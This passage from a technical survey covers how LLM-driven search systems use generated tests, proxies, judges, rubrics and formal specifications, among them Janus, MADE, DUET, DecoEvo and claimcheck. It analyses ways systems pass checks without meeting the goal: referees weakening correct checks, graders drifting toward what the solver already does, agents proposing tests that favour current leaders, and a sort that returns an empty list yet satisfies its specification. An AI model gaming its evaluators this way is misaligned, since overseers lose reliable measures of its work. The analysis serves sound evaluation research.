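Writing the tests first does not make them independent, though, because the same model may misread the goal in the same way both times. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compares how often models' solutions pass the models' own tests and the benchmark's. The pass rate was up to 40% higher on the models' own tests when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected answers, but the difference was at most 5% when a correct program supplied the answers. Wrong expected answers therefore seem to be a bigger weakness than poorly chosen inputs.

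*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Even when language models received an explicit description of the correct behaviour and inputs that trigger a fault, their corrected tests detected at most about 30% of faults.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examines 100 invalid tests and finds that 28 expected behaviour that the specification never requested. The paper proposes keeping only tests that agree with separately generated code. This should work well when a test invents an odd requirement, because the code is unlikely to repeat it. It should work much less well when the specification contains an ambiguous word, because the model usually reads the word the same way when writing the test and the code.

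### More accurate or only more agreeable

Repairing the solution and the verifier together can make the verifier more accurate, for example by fixing a crash that occurs when it receives a file name instead of a list. But the referee can also end a disagreement by weakening a correct check, and InfEngine's stopping rule counts both outcomes as success.

For optimisation tasks, the reference answer limits the damage because the score still comes from a comparison with it. For assistant tasks, repair seems more likely to make the verifier accept the solution than to make it accurate. The verifier agent has already seen the solution, there is no outside answer to expose a mistake that the solution and verifier share, and the ethanol example shows how little a verifier may end up checking. InfEngine at least keeps the verifier fixed during the search, unlike systems that evolve graders alongside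 candidates.

Ding and colleagues removed the verifier and the referee together, so their experiments can't show whether repair makes the generated verifiers more accurate or weaker. Since every task already has a trusted verifier, they could use it to check each generated verifier's results on the same outputs before and after repair. Repair would be making the verifiers more accurate if it mostly removed false rejections, but weakening them if false acceptances rose as well.

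EvoSyn selects tests without rewriting them, so it avoids the risk of weakening a check. Its human-written tests provide an outside standard, but only for choosing the strategy. On a new problem, the strategy uses only the record of passes and failures, and in the parcel example it would choose test 5 or 6.

That record could still be useful to a person. Test 5 separates programs A and D, and a person could decide in seconds whether a parcel that arrives an hour after the promised time counts as late. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) likewise finds that writing a correct specification still needs a human. But the question comes up only if at least one program implements a different reading of the goal. If all three programs had counted by day, they would each have passed all three tests, and EvoSyn would have discarded the problem as too easy.

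## Janus and DuoDiscover: cheap substitutes for an expensive measurement

EvoSyn has no true measure for a new problem. For many other goals, a true measure exists but is too slow or expensive to run on every candidate. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

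*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much evaluation times vary. Checking AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Testing one fast-charging plan on a physical battery takes about four days, and simulating one traffic-control design for a large data centre takes 11 to 27 hours.

The usual approach is to guide the search with a proxy that takes fewer resources to run and reserve the real measurement for the best candidates, as Google Cloud also advises. In Janus, a language model writes the proxies as ordinary programs and revises them while the search runs. A person still supplies the real measurement, so the model only has to predict its result, whereas in VeriEvolve the model has to interpret the goal itself.

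### Why a good proxy goes bad

A proxy can be accurate on the candidates it was fitted to but badly wrong on those found by a search that maximises its score. Liu and colleagues show this with green fluorescent protein, using brightness measurements that other researchers had already made for many variants. They fitted a proxy to variants close to the natural protein, froze it, and searched a much wider range of variants for high proxy scores. The proxy's score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness of the selected variants fell to about 2.9.

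Part of the explanation is that a search selects high-scoring candidates, and some of these are overrated rather than good. The rest is that optimised candidates no longer resemble the early ones. Suppose a proxy for packet loss is trained on ten lightly loaded networks. Loss stays near zero until traffic exceeds what the network can carry, then climbs steeply. The proxy would be right about all ten networks, but it would also predict almost no loss for a design that sends twice as much traffic as the network can handle, and a search for faster delivery would lead straight to such designs.

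Recalibration means measuring some of the candidates the search has picked and refitting the proxy to the results. These measurements come from where the proxy is most likely to be wrong, but they are few and overrepresent whatever the search currently favours. A general-purpose statistical model may need many more points to detect a sudden bend, such as one caused by a network's capacity limit. A language model may have learned about such limits in training and can write one into the proxy as a condition.

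Liu and colleagues tried this on a simulated network where many senders reply at once. The proxies predicted the number of senders at which packet loss first reaches 0.5%. Each was built from the same 12 simulations and tested on eight new network settings. The program written by a language model was off by an average of half a step between the sender numbers tested, while the best of five conventional models was off by just over two steps. This is one small example on a problem that textbooks cover well, so it probably shows the approach at its best.

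### Ten charging plans

Suppose a search has produced ten plans for charging a battery, and a proxy predicts how many charges the battery will survive under each. The last column shows the number a real test would give.

| Plan | Proxy's prediction | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,340 | 1,350 |
| B | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| C | 1,100 | 1,120 |
| D | 1,050 | 1,040 |
| E | 980 | 1,000 |
| F | 900 | 910 |
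| G | 850 | 830 |
| H | 760 | 780 |
| I | 700 | 690 |
| J | 600 | 620 |

The proxy puts 44 of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, and its rank correlation with the real results is 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. Its one mistake is to rank B above A, the best plan. A search that relied on the proxy would choose B and lose 150 charges. It would also store B with a score of 1,400, which B does not actually achieve, and reject A and any later plan predicted to score less than that.

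A proxy that swapped I and J instead would have exactly the same correlation and do no harm at all.

Now suppose there is enough money for one real test. Testing B, the favourite, gives 1,200, which removes the false record and makes A, with its prediction of 1,340, the obvious plan to test next. A second test would confirm that A is better than B, so two tests find the best plan, whereas testing every plan would take ten.

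The result can also be used to correct the proxy. Lowering every prediction by 200 would be a mistake, because A would drop to 1,140 and look worse than B. A better correction has to explain why B did badly when the other plans would not. Perhaps B heats the battery to 62 °C and the others stay below 45 °C. A proxy that penalised heat would then rank A first and give later hot plans lower scores. But one test can't establish that heat was the cause, because B probably differs from A in other ways that would explain the result equally well.

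### How Janus revises its proxies

A Janus proxy has two parts. The language model writes its structure, and an ordinary fitting procedure sets the adjustable numbers from real measurements. For the charging plans, a much simplified proxy might be:

```
proxy(plan):
    heat = estimate peak temperature from the plan's currents
    wear = a * average current + b * max(0, heat - c)
    return 1 - wear, estimated chance that the plan is valid
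```

The measurements determine a, b and c, so Janus can refit the proxy after new results without having the model rewrite it. If no values of a, b and c fit well, the proxy's structure needs to change.

The whole search works as follows:

1. Janus measures the first candidates directly, until it has enough results to fit proxies.
2. The language model receives the task, a description of the real measurement, some existing proxies and a record of their ranking errors. It writes a new proxy.
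3. A program runs the proxy under a time limit, fits its numbers to the stored measurements and scores how well it ranks the measured candidates.
4. The model writes new candidates by altering ones that have passed a real measurement. A few proxies score each new candidate, which then joins a waiting list.
5. At regular intervals, Janus picks a candidate from the list and measures it. Only a valid, measured candidate can become a parent of later ones or set a record.
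6. After each batch of measurements, Janus refits the proxies, chooses which to keep in use, and rescores the waiting list.

The fifth step limits the damage a bad proxy can do, because a false acceptance wastes only one measurement. False rejection is now the more serious error, because a good candidate that every proxy underrates may never be measured, leaving the mistake undetected. To guard against this, Janus periodically measures a new candidate without ranking it first.

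Janus keeps measurements of the best candidates, recent candidates, pairs on either side of the boundary between valid and invalid, and a varied selection of designs. This counteracts the search's tendency to produce near-copies of its current best design.

### Which proxies to trust, and where

Janus scores each proxy e by

F(e) = λ₁(1 − R) + λ₂N + λ₃ρ

R is the regret, which is low if the proxy's top few candidates include one that is nearly the best. N measures how well the proxy orders those top few, and ρ is the rank correlation over all stored candidates. The λs are weights, most of which goes to the first two terms. In the charging example, R would be zero for any shortlist of two or more, because the shortlist would include A.

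When Liu and colleagues used rank correlation alone, the final improvement over the starting program fell from 656% to 405% on an optical chip task, but only from 6.0% to 5.8% on a network task.

A proxy may be good at judging one type of design and poor at another, so Janus divides the candidates into regions by the similarity of their code and keeps a separate credit for each proxy in each region:

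credit = (1 − α)F + αg, where α = n / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of candidates from the region that Janus has measured after the proxy helped select them. The term g reflects how often those candidates were valid and beat the record, and by how much. The constant κ controls how fast this local evidence replaces the general score. If κ is 5, the two count equally after five measurements. The rule tends to underrate accurate proxies late in a run, when record-breaking candidates are rare.

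Similar code does not always behave similarly, as Liu and colleagues point out in criticising a rival method that predicts scores from code similarity. Janus uses similarity only to choose among proxies and to spot unusual designs, so it is less exposed to this problem.

### Dividing the budget

To decide which waiting candidate x to measure, Janus combines the predictions of the proxies with the most credit in its region:

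priority(x) = w₁ps + w₂pσ + w₃η

- s is the predicted quality.
- p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid.
- σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, based on the proxies' past errors and on how much they disagree about x.
- η is the novelty of the candidate's code.

The first term favours promising candidates and the second favours uncertain ones. Both contain p, so a candidate that will probably break a constraint scores low on both. The last term does not contain p, so unfamiliar designs can still be selected when the proxies predict they will fail, although candidates must first pass basic thresholds for predicted validity and quality.

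With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, a safe candidate with s = 0.9, p = 0.9, σ = 0.05 and η = 0.1 scores 0.85, and a riskier one with s = 0.6, p = 0.8, σ = 0.4 and η = 0.6 scores 0.76. Raising the weight on uncertainty from 0.5 to 1 puts the risky candidate ahead, by 0.92 to 0.88. The risky candidate is less likely to set a record, but measuring it would improve the proxies more.

Disagreement between proxies only partly indicates uncertainty, because proxies from the same language model may share a mistake, like the tests that misread "late" in the parcel example. Here, at least, the real measurements can eventually reveal such a mistake.

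### Five tasks and a saving of 59.1%

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a baseline that runs the same kind of search from the same starting program but has no proxies, so it measures every candidate. They gave both the same number of real measurements. The table shows how many each needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | What the candidate program decides | Baseline | Janus | Saving |
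|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | The current at each stage of a fast charge | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Network queue | When a router marks or drops packets | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Optical chip | The layout that sends two wavelengths to different outputs | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Chemical reactor | Feed rates and jacket temperatures over an hour | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Perishable stock | Daily deliveries to eight shops | 29 | 5 | 83% |

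The reported saving of 59.1% is the unweighted average of the last column. Janus also outperformed both the baseline and the best human-designed method in the comparison on all five tasks. The baseline scored below the human design on the optical chip and the reactor.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that researchers often compare such systems on too few runs to tell a better method from luck. Janus had three runs per task. If the two methods were equally good, Janus would lead on all five tasks about one time in 32, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing, but the size of the saving is much less certain.

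The two largest savings are also the hardest to attribute to calibration. On the reactor task, Janus reached the target with its third measurement, so it had at most two results to learn from. The language model's knowledge of chemistry may have made the proxies useful before any calibration, or an early candidate may have been good by chance. The average saving is 44% when the reactor and perishable-stock tasks are excluded.

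The evidence is better on the other three tasks, where Liu and colleagues also tested the proxies themselves. They fitted the first proxy and the most trusted later one to the same measurements, then used each to rank 40 later candidates that were not used in the fitting. The later proxy was better at picking the top three. Its score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the battery, 0.69 for the network queue and 0.92 for the optical chip, compared with 0.69, 0 and 0.61 for the first proxy. The later battery proxy had added terms for peak temperature and several kinds of wear. Without proxy revision, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the optical task.

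A poor proxy can give worse results than no proxy at all. One rival method fitted a conventional statistical model to numerical summaries of each program's code. It did worse than the baseline on four of the five tasks, though it used about as many tokens as Janus on most of them. Janus's advantage therefore can't come only from generating extra candidates.

The quality of the language model matters for the same reason. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Janus beat the baseline throughout the battery task. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, its improvement averaged over the measurement budget was lower than the baseline's (107% against 120%), and it overtook the baseline only by the end (206% against 188%). Someone using Gemini 2.5 Flash who could make only half the measurements might have done better without proxies.

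### When the saving is worth having

Janus used between 1.8 and 4.5 times as many tokens per measurement as the baseline. For the battery, the smaller number of measurements roughly cancelled this out. For the optical chip, multiplying the average token use by the number of measurements suggests that Janus used about 750,000 more tokens than the baseline to avoid eight simulations. That is worthwhile if each simulation takes ten hours, but not if it takes ten seconds.

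The "real" measurements in these experiments were also simulations, and smaller than the compute-heavy ones that create the problem. The battery task simulates 30 charging cycles and uses a formula to predict the battery's lifetime from them. The network task simulates eight seconds of traffic through a single bottleneck, six times per candidate, whereas the data-centre simulation covers 6,144 machines. Janus searches for designs that do well in the simulator. If the simulator omits something that matters in a physical battery, these measurements can't correct the omission.

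Physical tests are also noisy, while the network and stock simulations use the same random conditions for every candidate. Janus treats each real measurement as exact, so a laboratory would have to repeat the most important ones, as with the nanochat seeds, which would offset part of the saving.

Another experiment suggests that a proxy can remain useful when users change their priorities. The score for the optical chip adds up how much light of each wavelength reaches the right output and subtracts what reaches the wrong one. Liu and colleagues made one wavelength four times as important as the other and applied the new weights to an existing proxy's predictions, with no further measurements. The proxy scored 0.96 for its top three among 36 new candidates. This works only because the proxy predicts each part of the score separately; one that predicted only the total would have to be rebuilt.

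### A faster part in a slower system

Engineers often test one component because testing the whole system takes too long, but the result can be misleading. *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the chip company AMD, that uses coding agents to speed up the software that runs large AI models. In one case, an agent rewrote a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU, and the new version ran twice as fast when tested alone. But the software as a whole then handled 38% less work under realistic traffic, because the new kernel passed on its data in a different shape from the one the next kernel had been tuned for.

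Arbor doesn't use a proxy to decide what to keep. After every code change it runs the full benchmark, which can take an hour and which people supply rather than agents. It economises by choosing carefully what to try. An agent first estimates how much each part of the system could contribute. One version of Arbor then ranks the parts by

estimated value × share of attempts that worked + a bonus for parts it has seldom tried

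The estimates are guesses, and the benchmark results correct them. In one run, the agent expected the attention mechanism to provide 30% of the available gain and another group of operations to provide 10%. After several attempts to improve attention failed, the rule switched to the second group, where a single change made the system 19.4% faster.

This version improved performance by 30.1% in total, compared with 14% for an agent that had the same tools and chose its own targets. Another version had several agents change different files at the same time and ran one benchmark on the combined result. It improved performance by 33.4% but used more tokens. Benchmarking changes together allows more changes to be tested in the same number of runs, but a harmful change can be accepted along with helpful ones.

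Gupta and colleagues divide a computing budget among whole search systems. They start several systems on the same problem, stop the ones that make little early progress, and give their computing time to the rest. Early progress stands in for the final result, which takes more computing time to measure. With the same total budget, this did better than picking one system at random or running a fixed mixture of them.

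### When the target is open too

Janus and Arbor start with a measurement that someone has already accepted as the right one. *Scaling Autonomous Discovery Beyond the Evaluation Bottleneck* (2026) proposes relaxing this requirement with DuoDiscover, which searches jointly for an optimisation target and a measure that takes few resources to run.

That could help when nobody knows which measurable quantity would lead to a discovery. It also removes the fixed target that makes Janus's errors recoverable. A search that may choose both the target and the yardstick could settle on a target because it is easy to predict, even if nobody wants it. In the delivery example, distance is far easier to predict than cost, so the search could choose distance, and real measurements of distance would keep confirming that the yardstick works. Only a person or a separate measurement of cost could show that the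 target was wrong.

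## Goals with no single measure: voting among objectives and judging by parts

Unlike minimising the cost of a delivery plan, many goals have no final measurement, because they combine several aims or depend partly on somebody's judgement. "Find a fast algorithm for large problems" leaves open how large, and "draw a clear chart" leaves open who has to find it clear. Systems for such goals either combine many imperfect scores or split the goal into parts that are easier to judge. Some also change their criteria while the search runs.

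### Forty-two objectives for one algorithm

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to improve an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem SATLUTION's solvers work on, restricted to formulas in which every condition involves three variables. A program can easily check a single answer, but it is much harder to decide which of two algorithms is better, because one that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000, and large formulas take a long time to test.

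The system runs GPT-5.2 in four roles. A planner chooses which earlier candidates to build on, and a designer writes the code for new ones. An objective agent writes scoring functions, which Zhang and colleagues call objectives. A meta-agent reviews the objectives after every 20 proposed candidates and can raise or lower their influence. The combined record of the search contains 414 candidates and 42 objectives, including one a person wrote at the start. The early objectives fitted a curve to the results on small formulas and used it to predict the effort for formulas with 2,000 variables. Later ones mostly rewarded candidates for the largest formula size they had solved.

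The objectives change during the search, but the tests stay the same, so a new objective can rescore every earlier candidate from its stored results. Zhang and colleagues decided to keep the tests constant after first letting the objective agent propose new tests as well as objectives, according to the *Supplementary Information for "Scientific discovery as meta-optimization"*, which accompanied an earlier version of the paper. When the tests changed, a candidate could look better because it had faced an easier test, and the agent tended to propose tests that suited the current leading candidates.

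### Ranking by weighted vote

The system converts each objective's scores into ranks, with 0 for the best candidate, so that the units don't matter. It then compares every pair of objectives using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of candidates in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Two identical rankings have a τ of 1, and two exactly opposite ones have a τ of −1. Each objective then gets a weight:

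weight = max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

An objective's age is the number of rounds since the objective agent wrote it. An objective that mostly disagrees with the others gets a weight of zero. The system scales the weights to add up to 1, then computes a Borda count for each candidate, which here is the weighted average of the candidate's ranks divided by the worst possible rank. A score of 0 means the candidate ranks first on every objective with a nonzero weight.

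Suppose a company wants a better delivery service, and a language model has written three objectives: distance driven, fuel used and number of late parcels. Four plans rank as follows on each objective.

| Plan | Distance | Fuel | Late parcels | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | |

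Four plans make six pairs. Distance and fuel rank only B and C differently, so their τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Distance and lateness agree on two of the six pairs, which gives (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33. Fuel and lateness agree on three, which gives 0.

With three objectives, each median is the midpoint of two correlations. The medians are 0.17 for distance, 0.33 for fuel and −0.17 for lateness, which the formula raises to zero. If the model wrote the distance objective two rounds ago and the fuel objective one round ago, their age factors are 0.81 and 0.9, and scaling gives the weights in the table. Plan B's score is then (0.31 × 1 + 0.69 × 2) / 3 = 0.56.

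Plan A wins with a perfect score although it delivers the most parcels late. Distance and fuel measure nearly the same thing, so they agree and outvote the only objective that covers lateness. With equal weights, A and C would have tied. Ignoring the lateness objective would have been correct if it had been faulty. The meta-agent cannot restore that objective's vote because it can only multiply its weight, which is zero.

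### New formulas and a tuned baseline

Candidate 340, which won the vote, gives an extra push to conditions that have long been unsatisfied. The abstract of the earlier version of *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* reports that the number of steps grew as N^1.33 instead of N^2.51, where N is the number of variables. Doubling N would multiply the steps by about 2.5 instead of 5.7. On the largest formulas in that comparison, which had 1,810 variables, candidate 340 was about 67 times faster than the original algorithm.

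In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues test candidate 340 more strictly. They use formulas generated after the search and compare it with the original algorithm with tuned settings. Its advantage at 1,810 variables falls to 24.7 times. Most of the drop seems to come from the tuning, because the older figures imply about 6.4 million steps for the original algorithm and the tuned one needed 3.1 million. Candidate 340 also needed 31% more steps on the new formulas than in the search records. At 2,560 variables, it was more than 38 times faster.

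The number of steps on new formulas doesn't depend on any of the 42 objectives, so it is good evidence that the search found a better algorithm for these formulas, although each step may take longer than in the old one. The evidence for the growth rate is weaker. The revised estimate of N^1.46 would mean 1.7 times as many steps at 2,560 variables as at 1,810, but the actual number rose more than fourfold.

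The improvement also depends on the kind of formula. The search tested candidates only on "planted" formulas, which a program builds around a solution it has already picked. On hard 640-variable formulas without a planted solution, candidate 340 needed 74% more steps than the tuned original. Voting among the objectives could not have revealed this, because they all used results from planted formulas.

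### When the majority is wrong

The vote rests on the assumption that objectives which agree are more likely to be right. Sun and colleagues' proof about generated tests makes a similar assumption and also requires that the tests don't share mistakes.

The assumption held in some cases, such as objective 17, which rewarded candidates that did well on many small sizes even if they failed on large ones. It placed candidate 340 at 390th out of 414, which the new formulas show to be a bad mistake. Few other objectives ranked candidates this way, so its disagreement with the majority exposed the flaw.

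Weighted voting failed when Zhang and colleagues merged the results of several separate searches. Of the 32 objectives at that point, 16 extrapolated from small formulas, and many of those also used the test results wrongly. A test stops once the algorithm has solved more than half of the formulas, so the unsolved share in a successful test usually ends just below one half, but these objectives counted a slightly lower share as a sign of reliability. The 16 objectives agreed with one another and together received 55% of the total weight.

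Reducing each objective's weight with age would have fixed this slowly, because an objective keeps about a third of its weight after ten rounds. The meta-agent fixed it sooner, setting all 16 multipliers to zero by its sixth review. It based this decision on the purpose of the search, since agreement had given the objectives their influence. Even in the final set, a group of 23 closely related objectives holds 74% of the weight, and the meta-agent's adjustments raise its share to 90%.

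Zhang and colleagues also compared the vote with simpler ways of ranking candidates. Each run in the table tried 166 new candidates, starting from an algorithm that could solve most formulas with 453 variables.

| How the search ranked candidates | Largest size solved |
|---|---|
| The human-written objective alone, first run | 2,560 |
| The human-written objective alone, second run | 640 |
| Vote with meta-agent | 1,280 |
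| Vote without meta-agent | 905 |

The two runs with the human-written objective differ so much that a single run of each voting method isn't enough to tell which is best. The successful run also produced the fastest algorithm that Zhang and colleagues measured. It needed 68,000 steps at 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for candidate 340. Yet the human-written objective was among the 16 that the meta-agent had excluded from the vote.

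The vote does protect against some mistakes of a single objective. The human-written objective ranked candidate 247 second because its results on small formulas followed a neat curve, although nobody had tested the candidate above 320 variables. The vote ranked it 172nd. Three shorter runs with deliberately ill-suited objectives made no progress, so someone who doesn't know which objective is good may still be better off with a vote. The revised abstract no longer calls the vote "self-correcting".

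### Splitting a request into requirements

Zhang and colleagues could at least count steps. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, present a system called MADE for requests where no program supplies the score. An LLM judge grades every candidate, but it never has to answer a question as broad as "Is this chart good?". MADE works as follows:

1. A decomposer agent splits the request into separate requirements, such as "The chart is a scatter plot" and "The chart has a title".
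2. A creator agent produces four candidates. If they are programs, MADE runs them so that the judge can examine the result.
3. The judge gives each candidate a 1 or a 0 for every requirement and writes notes on what is missing. The candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets.
4. MADE keeps the best candidate, and the creator revises the better half using the judge's notes. In the experiments, this happened for up to three rounds.

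Splitting a request into parts lets a program check some of them, such as whether a chart has a title, and lets a person see what the search will reward. But a candidate can meet every requirement and still fail as a whole. For example, a decomposer might split "make this report more persuasive" into stating the consequences of doing nothing, answering the main objection and ending with a clear request. A report could do all three without persuading anyone. Google Cloud's fitted preference model at least starts from an expert's choices between whole reports.

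The requirements also all count equally, so a program that meets nine out of ten scores 0.9, even if the one it fails is that it must run on the user's data.

### Who graded MADE's results

Zhao and colleagues' main result comes from DevAI, a benchmark of software projects that each have a list of requirements. MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, counting each one only if the requirements it depends on were also met. GPT-Pilot, the best of three existing coding systems, met 39.9%. MADE's best first attempts met 48.5%, so evolution accounts for 13.4 of the 22 percentage points by which MADE beat GPT-Pilot.

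The share of projects that met every requirement fell instead, from 5.45% for GPT-Pilot to 3.64% for MADE's first attempts and 1.82% after evolution. These percentages match three, two and one out of 55 projects, so the decline could easily be due to chance. Still, meeting more requirements did not produce more finished software.

Zhao and colleagues do not report who graded the final DevAI results. GPT-4o was the judge during the search. If it also graded the final results, some of the rise may come from candidates it overrated.

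The paper states that the judge agent graded two other benchmarks. On the first, which tests reasoning and similar abilities, MADE raised the average score from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On the second, which tests chart drawing, the score rose from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100. The chart scores are somewhat more trustworthy because the grader compared each chart with a reference image, but neither result shows that an independent grader would find the same improvement.

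They also tested the judge's consistency by having it grade the same charts repeatedly, in one test with more randomness in its answers and in another with noise added to the images. Differences between charts accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores, so the judge was fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that its scores were correct.

Zhao and colleagues removed the evolution and the written notes in turn, but they didn't test MADE with a single overall grade in place of the separate requirements. That comparison matters most for MADE's design, and without it we can't tell how much judging the requirements separately helps.

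### Counting and judging in Catalyst

Catalyst ranked candidates by val_bpb in its nanochat run, but no comparable metric exists for the quality of a theory. In Catalyst's mode for finding scientific explanations, Imbue divides theory quality into five parts, each scored between 0 and 1, and combines counting with judgement.

| Part | What a program counts | What agents judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The share of experiments for which the theory makes a prediction | Which experiments are relevant, and which theory's predictions came closest |
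| Soundness | – | How serious the theory's logical and mathematical flaws are |
| Completeness | – | Which theory explains the phenomenon most fully |
| Length | The words in the main part | Where the main part begins and ends |
| Instructions | – | Whether the theory follows the user's guidance |

The prediction score comes closest to an ordinary verifier. An agent receives a theory and the set-ups of up to ten experiments, but not their results, and predicts what happened. It may decline to predict if the theory doesn't cover an experiment. Another agent compares the predictions with the results. A well-written but wrong theory can fail this test because the results come from experiments, not from anyone's opinion. A program could do the comparison if the theories predicted numbers, but many predictions are descriptions, such as "the neurons will split into fewer groups".

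Completeness has nothing comparable to check it against, and a program can't measure it because it depends on what a reader would still want to know. Instead, an agent reads the competing theories and ranks them, so a theory can score well because its rivals are poor. Imbue's extreme example of the gap between prediction and explanation is the full training program, which "explains" and perfectly predicts anything that happens in a neural network, but nobody learns anything from it.

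Imbue tried this scoring on one question, why neurons in a small network move in groups during training. With three of the four language models it tested, the search moved towards the right explanation within five rounds. People at Imbue labelled by hand which theories were right, comparing them with an explanation they had already worked out with Catalyst's help, so the standard was not fully independent. Imbue does not report how often the higher-scoring of two theories was the right one.

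### Changing the grader during the search

MADE fixes its requirements before the search begins, so a requirement that the decomposer omits never affects the score. DUET and DecoEvo try to discover such omissions from the candidates. Both systems evolve written instructions for a language model.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) pairs a solver agent that does tasks with a grader agent that scores and criticises the results. Both usually start with no instructions. Another agent revises the grader's instructions in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds, so that the effect of each change is clear. The updates use no reference answers, but a separate set of labelled tasks determines when to stop and which versions to keep. Gao and colleagues report similar results without this set.

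The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.8. Grader agreement is how often the grader and the benchmark's own evaluator prefer the same one of two outputs, so guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | Solver's score, before → after | Grader agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 → 96.5 | 67.9% → 75.0% |
| Office work in spreadsheets (GDPval) | 47.6 → 52.2 | 68.4% → 78.5% |
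| Customer service | 80.3 → 89.4 | 88.7% → 89.3% |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 → 84.7 | 71.9% → 72.8% |

The solver improved on all four benchmarks, but the grader improved clearly only on the first two. For the financial questions, the benchmark's evaluator is an LLM judge, and Gao and colleagues collected no human judgements. Each pair in the last two benchmarks contains one success and one failure, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the original grader could already distinguish such clear-cut cases. This is plausible for customer service but not for spreadsheet editing, where the grader still fails to pick the correct workbook more than a quarter of the time.

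The solver's improvement may not depend on a better grader, either. DUET normally favours tasks whose grades have recently changed. When Gao and colleagues gave it the financial tasks in a fixed order instead, the grader ended at 62.7% agreement, worse than before training, but the solver still reached 95.9, almost as high as with the improved grader.

DUET at least doesn't directly reward its grader for giving high grades. If a system rewarded its grader whenever the solver's score rose, the grader could easily raise the score by asking for things the solver already does. *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this. Its solver answers open-ended questions, a rubric generator writes a list of weighted criteria for each question, and an LLM judge grades the answers against that list.

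DecoEvo never uses the solver's overall score to decide whether the generator has improved. It looks for faults in the criteria in two other ways:

- **Missing requirements.** An auditor sees the question and the criteria, but no answers or scores, and points out what the criteria omit.
- **Missed differences.** DecoEvo collects pairs of answers that received nearly the same score. An auditor decides which answer is better before it sees the criteria, then explains why they missed the difference.

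Suppose the criteria for a medical question cover accuracy and clarity but not warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Two answers score the same, although only one contains such a warning. The auditor selects the answer with the warning, and DecoEvo revises the generator's instructions so that future criteria cover such warnings. The solver's score may well fall as a result, and a system that rewarded high scores would penalise the change.

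DecoEvo accepts a new generator only if it does clearly better on at least one of the two audits and not much worse on the other. The audits use questions that played no part in the revision. DecoEvo compares two versions of the solver using the same criteria, so neither gets an easier test.

Chen and colleagues also built a version that does reward the generator for raising the solver's score. The table shows average scores out of 100 on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' official graders assigned these scores using criteria that were unavailable during the search.

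| Model | No optimisation | Fixed criteria | Generator rewarded for solver's score | DecoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 65.0 |

Changing the criteria helped only when the changes did not depend on the solver's score. With all three models, the version that rewarded high scores did worse than keeping the criteria fixed, and with GPT-4o it did worse than no optimisation. Each average comes from five runs that vary by only a few tenths of a point, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

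DecoEvo's auditors may still share the solver's blind spots, because the same language model writes the answers, generates the criteria, grades and audits.

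## Formal specifications and optimisation models written from text

DecoEvo uses language models to write its criteria and to grade answers against them. A language model can also translate a goal into a formal specification, a precise statement in a mathematical language, and leave the checking to a proof tool or a mathematical solver. These tools apply a specification exactly as written, including any mistake in the translation.

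### A proof about an empty list

Suppose a person asks for a program that sorts a list. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe a specification for this request that requires only ordered output:

```
sort(input) returns output
    ensures: for all positions i < j, output[i] <= output[j]
```

An "ensures" line states what must be true of the result. A proof tool tries to show that a program meets this condition for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs somebody chose. Now take this program:

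```
sort(input):
    return an empty list
```

An empty list has no elements that could be out of order, so the condition holds for any input. The proof that the program meets the specification is correct, but the specification is wrong because it doesn't require the output to contain the elements of the input.

The obvious repairs also leave gaps. The empty list still passes if every element of the output must occur in the input. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 1]. The missing line is:

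```
    ensures: every value occurs as often in output as in input
```

Only one list meets both conditions for a given list of numbers, so a program has to sort to pass.

A specification can also contradict itself. If the output must be both sorted and identical to the input, no program can pass for an unsorted list, and the user will soon notice that every candidate fails. Contradictory assumptions about the input are more dangerous. If a specification covers only lists with more than ten and fewer than five elements, it covers no lists, so a proof tool can verify any program against it.

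### AutoICE writes the code and its specification

*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a natural-language requirement into C code with a formal specification. A language model writes the code first, then writes the specification from the requirement and the code. Luo and colleagues chose this order because ACSL, the specification language, is harder for language models than C. As with InfEngine's verifiers, the risk is that the specification describes what the code does instead of what the person asked for.

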